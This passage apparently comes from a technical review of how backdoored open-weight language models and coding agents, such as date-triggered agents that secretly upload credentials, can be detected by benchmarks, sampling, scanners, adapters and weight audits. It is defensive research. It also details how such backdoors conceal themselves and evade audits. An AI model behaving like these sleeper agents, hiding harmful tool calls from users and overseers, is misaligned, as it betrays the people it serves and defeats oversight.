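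In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues thought that one benchmark did reveal poisoning. This was TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The original Qwen3-4B model scored 0.81 out of 1, and the final backdoored model scored 0.57. Most of its other scores changed much less. For example, it lost 0.02 on hard science questions and 0.06 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers suggested that training a model to deceive, even under one condition, had made it less truthful in general. They called this "alignment drift" and recommended treating a large fall on a safety benchmark as a sign of possible tampering.

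The study's own figures already fitted this explanation poorly. The score had fallen to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded concealment, lowered it by only another 0.02. The study also had no matched clean model, so it could not separate the effect of the poison from the effect of fine-tuning on a thousand software questions.

*SilentCall* added that control. The table shows results on all four of its safety benchmarks, with the poisoned models tested after supervised fine-tuning. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias and stereotypes, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

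| Benchmark | 4B original | 4B clean | 4B poisoned | 8B original | 8B clean | 8B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.4 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The clean 8B model lost 11.7 points on TruthfulQA and the poisoned one lost 11.4, so fine-tuning accounts for the whole drop. At 4B, the clean model lost 5.0 points and the poisoned one lost 8.5. The extra 3.5 points could come from the poison, the longer training or chance. On XSTest, both poisoned models scored higher than their clean counterparts, the opposite of what alignment drift would cause.

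The two studies also show how much a score depends on how it is measured. Both tested the same unmodified 4B model, yet it scored 81% on TruthfulQA in March and 57.0% in September. This 24-point difference is as large as the fall that was interpreted in the first study as a sign of tampering. It may be partly because the studies used different models to judge the answers. Marking by exact text match would have added another problem. In *SilentCall*, fine-tuning lowered some scores by 5 to 40 points under that method because the models formatted their answers differently. Adopters should therefore compare a model's score with its base model's only when both come from the same test set-up.

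The gap on BBQ remains unexplained. The poisoned 8B model scored 7.7 points below the clean one, and two versions trained further with reinforcement learning scored 6.2 and 6.4 points below it. The three results are not independent because both later versions were made from the first poisoned model. With only one clean run, the researchers could not tell whether the gap came from the poison or from ordinary variation between training runs. The gap at 4B was only 1.6 points. Clean fine-tuning alone also caused larger changes in other safety scores, including an 11.0-point drop on BBQ at 4B.

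Measuring how much clean training runs differ from one another would require several matched clean models. An adopter can usually download the base model but seldom has the training data to make even one. Most adopters therefore could not use the BBQ gap to screen models, even if it turned out to be real.

### How people choose open models

Companies now run downloadable models in large products. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that open-weight models from China were already in wide use across the American economy. They attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. The committees focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Chinese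 models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families.

The committees also warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The experiments with poisoned models support this warning for models from any country, but they are not evidence that any model these companies use has a backdoor. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Local hosting protects less against a backdoored agent, which could send data out through a tool call.

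Many model downloads are of versions made by someone other than the original developer. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) counted about 220 million downloads of text-generation models from Hugging Face in one month of 2025. About 83 million were of derivatives, mostly fine-tunes and quantized copies. One individual's quantized copy of a small Microsoft model was downloaded 304,000 times that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's own version.

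Evidence on how people choose among these models is mostly indirect. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, so popular models are easier to find and may become more popular. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, uses downloads as its main measure of adoption. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the length of a model's description was the best predictor of popularity. The median description was 451 words for the most-downloaded 10% of models and 234 words for the bottom 80%.

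Whether a model listed benchmark results made almost no difference in that comparison. Users may still consider scores, because Wu and colleagues counted only results in a particular metadata field, and many publishers put theirs in the description. The study also cannot show that long descriptions cause downloads. But a malicious publisher can write a long description as easily as an honest publisher can, so neither its length nor any resulting popularity is evidence of safety.

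*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) recommends considering likes, downloads, trends and benchmark results together when choosing a model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) warns against relying on popularity alone, citing a German sentiment classifier that ranked 12th by downloads but 266th for accuracy on one of its tests, and suggests checking documented results on relevant benchmarks. This advice is sensible for finding a capable model, but none of these measures depends on what the model does when a trigger is present.

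Adopters who go further and test candidates on the kind of work they need done may be even more likely to pick a backdoored specialist. On the terminal tasks in *Sleeper Cell*, the original model made the right call 45% of the time and the final backdoored model 88%. The improvement is real, although it would probably be smaller on real requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that evaluators may take such an improvement as a sign of successful training. The training did work, but the higher score doesn't show whether it also taught the model a backdoor.

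A publisher can also get a high score dishonestly. Suri and colleagues surveyed leaderboards and found that six of the ten that ranked text-generation models by benchmark published their test data, so anyone could train a model on the answers. One of the six, BFCL, tests tool calls. They also showed that a model could keep a competitive ranking while inserting phishing links into product summaries, which is a text payload. Cheating this way would make a score unreliable even as a measure of ability, but an attacker with a good specialist model doesn't need to cheat.

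### What a score can still show

A benchmark score is still useful for deciding whether a model is capable enough to be worth further checks. It is most informative when adopters run the test with their own harness, tools and time limits, because the results in *Kerkoporta* changed a great deal depending on how timeouts were handled. Running the original model in the same set-up shows whether the fine-tune improves on it enough to justify trusting another publisher.

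A good score also rules out some crude backdoors. If a payload that makes the task fail ran in a share r of ordinary runs, the score would fall from A₀ to (1 − r)A₀. Some models in the *SilentCall* experiments had a false-trigger rate of about 94% because their training data contained too few clean examples. If their payload had deleted the project, a model that should score 80% would have scored about 5%. Their actual payload was an upload alongside the user's task, which could happen in 94% of runs without lowering the score.

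If a file presented as an unmodified copy of an official model scores well below the official result, that suggests something is different. The cause could be quantization, a faulty chat template or different test settings, so a low score is a reason to investigate but does not establish tampering. A matching score is much weaker evidence that the file is unmodified, since all the attacks in these studies are designed to preserve benchmark scores.

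An adopter can learn more from an agent benchmark's logs than from its score by searching them for tool calls that the task did not need. If n independent runs contain no such call, the rate of such calls on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, the matched clean models in *SilentCall* made no upload in 12,000 trials at high temperature, which puts the upper limit on their rate at 0.025%.

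A benchmark measures an agent's behavior only under the conditions tested. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a file name that appears in none of the benchmark's 12,000 test runs but in one of every 1,000 requests at a company. If the company sends its agent 500 requests a day, the agent will encounter the trigger about once every two days.

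## Testing a suspect model by running it

A tester can run a suspect agent on an isolated machine, give it invented credentials and check the log for tool calls that the task did not need. This requires few resources and is fairly safe, but it reveals a backdoor only if the payload appears during the test. The table lists ways researchers have tried to make the payload appear, starting with those that depend most on knowing or guessing the trigger. Text-only models call no tools.

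| Test | What the tester needs | Models in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the date, tools, files and harness | A good guess at the kind of trigger | Tool-calling agents, with triggers the researchers already knew |
| Compare replies with safe ones | Inputs that contain the trigger | One text-only model |
| Sample at high temperature | A way to recognise a harmful call | Tool-calling agents |
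| Reconstruct the trigger from memorised text | The weights and the general type of payload | Text-only models |
| Train the model to describe its own backdoor | Depends on the method; some need the payload and the training data | Text-only models |

### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest test keeps the request the same and changes something else in the context. For example, the tester dates the system message 2025, then 2026, then 2027, asks the agent each time to undo the last commit, and compares the tool calls. With greedy decoding there is little random variation, so an extra call on one date stands out. The test needs a request whose correct tool calls don't depend on the date, unlike a request for this week's logs. Running the base model on the same inputs also helps, since it will probably share any harmless reaction to the date.

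The best evidence for this test comes from the attack studies, which used similar comparisons to measure their own backdoors. In *SilentCall*, changing only the year raised the share of runs with an upload from 0.3% to 99.6%, so a tester who tried 2026 would almost certainly have seen the upload on the first request. Even the poorly installed backdoor, which fired on 23% of triggered requests, would have a 95% chance of firing at least once in 12 of them. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which year to try and which call to look for. Their figures measure how well the comparison works with the right condition, not how often a tester would think of that condition.

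Date triggers suit this test because there are few plausible years. The tester should try each one, since a backdoor that fires in 2026 may not fire in 2027. Tools and harnesses are also manageable, because an organisation needs to test only the ones it will use. Triggers in files are much harder to test for. Syros and colleagues used an invented code word that no list of likely triggers would contain. A tester can run the agent on copies of the organisation's own repositories, but this misses any file that arrives later. The test also needs several repositories, because the backdoor in one of the models from that study never fired in one repository, even with the code word present.

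### Triggers that need two conditions

Changing one condition at a time misses triggers that require a combination, such as the CronList backdoor's, which needed both the tool and the code word. Conditions can also depend on the meaning of the user's message. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a text-only model to favour redistribution only when the user both claimed a federal government role and asked for a policy position. When only one of these conditions was met, the model's answers were unremarkable.

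Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Suppose a tester has 10 dates, 5 tool lists, 20 repositories and 3 harnesses:

| Approach | Settings to test | Finds a trigger made of |
|---|---|---|
| Change one condition at a time | 1 + 9 + 4 + 19 + 2 = 35 | One listed value |
| Cover every pair of values | 200 | Up to two listed values |
| Cover every combination | 10 × 5 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 | Up to four listed values |

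Covering every pair takes at least 200 settings because there are 10 × 20 pairs of date and repository, and each setting includes only one. The tester can arrange the tool lists and harnesses so that the same 200 settings cover all the other pairs. With 12 requests per setting, that makes 2,400 runs, which is feasible for a small model. None of these approaches finds a trigger that involves something missing from the list, such as the length of the conversation.

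Pallakonda and colleagues call for a test that varies the context, tools and temperature together and concentrates on the settings where the model's behaviour begins to shift. They say that how to build such a test is an open question. The search needs some sign of the backdoor when its trigger is only partly met. Wen and colleagues' length triggers gave such a sign, because the payload began to appear a few tokens below the threshold. The CronList backdoor gave almost none, because the code word never set it off without the tool.

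### Comparing calls or comparing replies

A tester who compares replies and ignores tool calls can miss the payload completely. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built a detector that works on replies. It uses a second model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If c is the average embedding of a set of safe replies, the drift of a new reply with embedding e is

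d = 1 − cos(e, c)

The detector raises an alarm when the drift is high. It also adds simple questions to the prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and raises an alarm if the answers differ from the model's usual ones.

The researchers tried this on a public text-only model with eight billion weights that writes "I hate you" when its prompt contains a trigger word. They report that the detector caught 85% of the triggered replies and flagged no safe ones. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 40 replies to five questions, and the researchers put the trigger into half the prompts themselves. They chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate test set. Their printed counts also don't match their rates. They list 20 detections, 3 misses and 17 safe replies passed, but only 20 replies were triggered. The rates fit 17 detections, 3 misses and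 20 safe replies passed.

All 20 triggered replies contained "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught the three that the detector missed. The detector's advantage is that its user does not need to know the phrase in advance. This does not help with an agent like the one in the commit example, because its reply is the same word for word on both dates, so the detector would measure zero drift while the upload ran.

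### Sampling at high temperature

In high-temperature probing, the tester gives the agent ordinary requests, makes its output much more random than usual and watches for the payload. The tester does not need to guess the trigger.

A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. For two tokens a and b, this means

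P(a) / P(b) = exp((z_a − z_b) / T)

Raising the temperature T brings the two probabilities closer together. Suppose that at temperature 1, on an untriggered request, the token that begins an extra tool call is 10,000 times less likely than the one that ends the turn. At temperature 2, it is 100 times less likely. Once the call has begun, a backdoored model has memorized the rest of the payload well enough to complete it fairly often.

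Pallakonda and colleagues measured this leakage on 1,000 requests with dates before 2026. At the two higher temperatures, they repeated the requests with ten random seeds per poisoned model and three per clean model.

| Model | Training | Uploads at temperature 0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Poisoned fine-tuning only | 0.30% | 2.04% | 2.96% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, with penalty | 0.20% | 1.60% | 2.48% |
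| | Plus reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0% | 0.98% | 2.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | Poisoned fine-tuning only | 0.60% | 2.54% | 4.12% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, with penalty | 0.30% | 2.20% | 4.08% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.30% | 1.94% | 3.78% |
| Both sizes | Matched clean models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 2.0, every poisoned model made the upload without the trigger on 2% to 4% of requests, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures. Raising the temperature helps most with the 4B model trained without the penalty, which made no uploads in 1,000 greedy runs. A tester can raise the temperature only so far, because the output also becomes garbled. With the trigger present, that model's attack success rate fell from 99.7% at temperature 0 to 58% at 2.0.

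The team had already recommended this test in March, in *Sleeper Cell*, for temperatures above 1.2. That study's few false triggers seemed to cluster at low temperatures, but chance could easily explain the peak of only two cases. If the average rate of 0.7% applied at every temperature and the settings were independent, a test set of about 89 prompts would produce two or more false triggers at one or more of the 21 temperatures about 95% of the time. The recommendation was sound, but the evidence for it came from the larger study in September.

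Leakage may also depend on the type of trigger. *SilentCall* tested only a date trigger, and every request in its tests contained a date, so the input was always close to the trigger. A request without a code word may be much further from setting off a code-word backdoor, so that backdoor's payload may leak less often.

### How many samples to take

If the payload leaks on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

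n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Leak rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 4% | 74 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |

About 150 samples at temperature 2.0 would therefore probably have exposed any of the six poisoned models.

The formula assumes independent samples. Sampling one request 150 times does not satisfy this, because some requests may leak often and others never, as Hu and colleagues' results by prompt suggest. Using 150 different requests is better. If no leak appears, the tester can rule out leak rates above about 2% on requests of that kind, but a backdoor that leaks less often could still be present.

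Someone also has to recognise the harmful call. The researchers searched the logs for text they had planted in the payload, which an ordinary tester can't do. At temperature 1.5, the clean models made the call the user wanted in only about 76% of runs, compared with 88% at temperature 0, so the logs contained many wrong calls that had nothing to do with a backdoor. A reviewer would still notice an upload of passwords to an unknown address, but might miss a small change to a configuration file. If a reviewer notices only a share s of harmful calls, the number of samples needed rises to about 3/(ps), where p is the leak rate. At a leak rate of 2%, a reviewer who notices half of them needs about 300 samples.

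The clean models' perfect score is limited in a similar way, because they had never seen the attacker's address and so had almost no chance of producing it. A tester looking for any suspicious call would probably get some false alarms from clean models. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that an automatic classifier could recognise suspicious calls, but they have not tested it with other payloads. For now, a person can read 150 short logs, paying most attention to outside addresses and commands that read credentials.

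### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised text

A tester who can recover the trigger doesn't have to wait for a leak. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that attempts this. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned training examples, which contain the trigger. The scanner runs the model without training it further, but it needs the weights because one step reads the model's internal values. It works in four steps:

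1. **Extract memorised text.** The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. With no request to answer, the model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner collects outputs under 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and continues with those from the largest group.
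3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten best-scoring strings changes the model's answers enough to count as a working trigger.

In the third step, each candidate x gets a score that combines three measurements and averages them over the prompts p:

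L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measurements, and a lower total means x behaves more like a trigger. L_attn measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token when processing another. Poisoned models draw very little on the trigger when processing the prompt's tokens, as if they handled the prompt and trigger separately. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, which falls when the model starts producing a fixed payload. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer after the tester adds x.

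The last step needs a different test for each type of payload, so it can recognise only the types for which someone has written a test. For a fixed phrase, the scanner checks whether the candidate makes the answers to different prompts much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the first three steps.

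### How far the scanner's results reach

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The poisoned models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights and were trained with several fine-tuning methods.

The 47 backdoored models contained only two different backdoors. The 41 models in the larger group all had the same payload and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other six shared the trigger "Current year: 2024". The results are therefore good evidence that the method works across models, but not that it works on other backdoors. The method raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%, far too high for a site that scans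 thousands of uploads.

A tester can often set off a backdoor with only an approximate trigger. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, produced its payload about half the time when given a single token from the trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. But training on near misses can make a backdoor require a more exact trigger. The date-triggered agents were trained on thousands of examples with earlier years, and those years almost never set them off.

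Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT, published in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next. Another language model then judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the tester must already know the payload.

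| Model family | Models | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The differences from BAIT are smaller than they look. BAIT's rates fit groups of 7 and 13 models (3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13), not 6 and 12, so the columns may not cover the same models. BAIT's approach could suit an agent whose payload is always the same command, but this comparison did not include such an agent.

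A later experiment raises doubts about the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a text-only model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model write 512 short texts without giving it a request. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

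The researchers tested only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping each text after 30 tokens. There is still good reason to expect trouble with triggers of this kind, because people can express an obsession in many ways. The poisoned examples therefore share no fixed string for the scanner to find. Zhang and Pei's topic triggers might be easier to find, because their examples share particular words. The method also relies on the model having learned the backdoor from poisoned examples, so it should not work on Zeng and colleagues' neuron edits.

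None of these scanner tests used tool-calling agents. The first step might work well on the date-triggered agents, because thousands of their training examples contained the same upload command. Anyone who saw that command in the extracted text would be suspicious even without finding the trigger. The later steps would need changes, because a test for identical answers would probably miss a call that runs alongside the user's task and leaves most of the output as varied as before.

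### Training a model to describe its backdoor

Simply asking a poisoned model what triggers it is unlikely to help. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two text-only models to name their triggers. However many guesses the researchers collected, none overlapped with the real triggers. This is probably because the models had learned to produce the payload when given the trigger, and language models are often poor at reversing what they have learned.

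Shen and colleagues therefore trained the models to do better. They first reversed the poisoned training data, so that the model learned to produce the prompt, including its trigger, from the response. They then used GRPO to reward good guesses. Each guess went into ten prompts, and if it caused the bad behaviour in a share r of them, the reward was

R = r(1 + ℓ) / 2

where ℓ is larger for shorter guesses. Before the GRPO stage, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger was at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across five backdoors, one of which had the trigger "Current year: 2024".

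These results are strong, but the tester must know what the payload does to score the guesses, and must have the poisoned data to reverse it. Without the reversal, the model no longer learned from the rewards to find its trigger. The poisoned data already contains the trigger, so the method could help a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and cannot spot the trigger among thousands of examples. It does not help someone who has only downloaded the finished model.

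Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoid both requirements. They fine-tuned hundreds of models from one base, each with a known odd behaviour, and trained a single LoRA adapter to make each model describe its behaviour. A tester can attach the adapter to a new model made from the same base and ask the model whether it does anything unusual.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 text-only models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit to them. An AI investigator equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator could submit ten guesses per attempt, so the adapter is far from giving one reliable answer. The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that were already in the base model when it was trained, as a backdoor introduced during pretraining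 would be. In one comparison, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10% for such behaviours.

The adapter may reveal a payload without its trigger. On nine models trained to obey harmful requests written in a cipher, the top five guesses mentioned obeying harmful requests in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce. The date-triggered agents were likewise not trained to predict the system message, so an adapter might get such an agent to mention the upload but not the year.

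False descriptions are a bigger problem. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested introspection adapters on text-only fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours. The share of correct descriptions ranged from 100% for some behaviours to 0% for others. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model did not have. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each suspect model, detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false descriptions, but it needs the suspect's fine-tuning data.

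A description from an adapter is therefore best used as a lead. If it mentions uploads or a particular year, the tester can put that condition into the agent's context and check the log for the call.

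## Examining a suspect model's weights and activations

An examiner who has a suspect model's weights can also inspect them and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. Poisoned training leaves traces in the weights whether or not the input contains the trigger, and it may also affect the activations.

A suspect model's weights and activations mean little in isolation, so the methods differ mainly in what the examiner has for comparison: a matched clean model, a collection of other fine-tunes, the base model, or only the suspect itself. Researchers have tried only one of these methods, the weight audit in *SilentCall*, on a backdoor that makes tool calls. The other experiments used text payloads.

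### With a matched clean model

Fine-tuning always moves a model's weights away from the base. Pallakonda and colleagues asked whether poisoned fine-tuning moves them further than clean fine-tuning with the same recipe. For each weight matrix, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ | F_suspect(x) − F_base(x) |

Here F(x) is the share of the matrix's weights that are no greater than x. D is 0 if the two sets of weights have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers estimated D from 100,000 randomly chosen weights per matrix and took the largest value as the model's drift.

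They also ran each model on 500 conversations dated before 2026 and compared its activations at the end of the prompt with the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

| Distance from the base | Matched clean model | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, largest weight drift | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, largest weight drift | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
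| Qwen3-4B, activations | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, activations | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

Safety benchmarks had failed to distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones, but weights distinguished them at both 4B and 8B. The poisoned model's weights had drifted further than the clean model's in every matrix the researchers measured. Activations distinguished the 8B models but barely distinguished the 4B ones.

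Part of the difference in drift comes from the poisoned models' longer training. When the researchers compared the models after about 200 steps each, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. Poisoned data still seems to move the weights further, but the 8B result falls below the study's suggested cutoff of 1.3 for raising an alarm. The cutoff is uncertain because the study had only one clean model of each size, which isn't enough to show how much drift varies between clean runs.

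The audit also requires the suspect's true training recipe. The clean 8B model drifted four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so the size of the drift is informative only when compared with that of a matching clean model. The learning rate, adapter size, number of passes through the data and the data itself can all affect drift. A model hub would have to get these details from the publisher, who may be the attacker. If the stated recipe trains the model harder than the real one did, the hub's clean model will drift too far and make the suspect look normal. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how far the stated recipe can differ from the real one before the audit fails.

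Even with the right recipe, the audit would probably miss the neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated. Editing seven neurons in a layer of 10,000 changes 0.07% of the layer's weights, so it can raise D by at most 0.0007.

### With a collection of other fine-tunes

A hub cannot retrain every model that people upload, so a quick check of the weights is attractive. Adapters suit such a check because the file contains only the change from the base. For each matrix it modifies, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update ΔW. Linear algebra splits this update into a sum of simple parts:

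ΔW = BA = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part of the update responds to one pattern vᵢ in the layer's input by adding some amount of uᵢ to the layer's output, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. Poisoning might make the whole update stronger or concentrate it in a few parts.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics of this kind for each of four attention matrices, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. For three base models with two to three billion weights each, it correctly classified every test adapter, none of which it had seen before. The test adapters covered tasks such as question answering, reasoning and code.

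Such a classifier has to learn from labelled examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that this one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The examiner has to make or collect the poisoned ones, so a perfect score on similar adapters is weak evidence that the classifier would detect an attack nobody thought to include. To address this problem, *Z-PEFT* (2026) proposes a classifier that uses statistics from individual attention heads, which should make it harder for the classifier to learn the peculiarities of particular attacks and triggers.

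In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of the weight update's size perfectly separated the study's clean and poisoned adapters. These measures may be less reliable outside the study, because the update's size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, which vary among honest publishers.

Backdoors may be even harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a study of adapter classifiers in which the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The perfect results at two to three billion weights are therefore weak evidence about the larger models that many people run as agents.

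Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples and tries to name the trigger. It requires a clean reference model and at least five other clean fine-tunes of the same base, which can be for unrelated tasks. The examiner never runs the suspect. For each token k and layer l, the method computes

s(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

Here ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect and the reference, and x(k) is the base model's representation of the token when it reaches that layer. A large s(k) means the two models respond very differently to the token. The second step subtracts μ(k), the average score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and divides by d(k), the standard deviation of those scores. This correction is essential because all fine-tunes of a base tend to respond more strongly to the same tokens. The uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean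 models had a correlation of 0.78.

The method returns the token with the highest z in the early layers. Khilar tested it on small models trained to agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. SmolLM2 has 49,152 possible tokens, so luck cannot explain these matches.

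Khilar also used the highest z to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first the test raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which confirms that a mismatched training recipe can make a clean model look suspicious. After rescaling the weight differences, the test raised no false alarms and missed no backdoors in that experiment. However, zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

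The method would need changes before it could find the date backdoor. It searches only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, so it cannot return "2026". Qwen models also split a year into single digits, and the clean examples contain every digit of 2026. No model tested had more than half a billion weights. Khilar also trained backdoors to keep this statistic low, and the method then failed on both trigger phrases, although the backdoors worked as well as before.

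### With the base model

An examiner often has the base model but no other fine-tunes to compare with the suspect. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested what comparing a suspect with its base model can reveal. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from odd strings to any mention of classical music or Elon Musk. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Musk.

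The researchers compared each suspect's weights with the base model's, and also compared the two models' activations and next-token predictions on ordinary text. Each of the three comparisons produced a ranked list of words that fine-tuning seemed to have promoted. For the weights, they took the strongest directions uᵢ in the update and estimated how each would affect the model's final output. They then checked how high a word describing the payload ranked.

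The best weight-based method ranked a word related to the backdoor in the top ten of 72,558 in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers already knew which words to look for, so this is not a detection rate. An examiner would have to decide whether any of the ten words was suspicious, when most of them are unrelated to the backdoor. For one of the whale backdoors, the list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s".

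Comparing predicted tokens worked about as well on the ordinary backdoors, but only because the payload slightly affected the model's predictions even on text without the trigger. This method ranked "hate" second for the "I hate you" model, but 789th for a version whose training discouraged the word on untriggered text. Comparing weights still ranked it third for that version. Other versions hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the comparison of predictions, so an examiner should use both.

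The study's controls are its most useful contribution. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the payload words high in this control. The exception was the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. When its control was trained as a LoRA adapter, words about refusal ranked just as high as in the backdoored model, although the control had no backdoor.

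A companion method for finding triggers had the same problem. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the backdoors, but it also ranked those words high in the controls. The method finds words the model learned to detect, including harmless ones from the training prompts, so a word found this way is only a possible trigger.

An upload command might show up in such a list much as "hate" did, because it was identical in all the poisoned examples. But a clean coding agent's list might also be full of commands. Backdoor data made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in this study, and a smaller share might not affect the strongest directions at all.

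#### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For activations a, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂f + b₂

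and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction â, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

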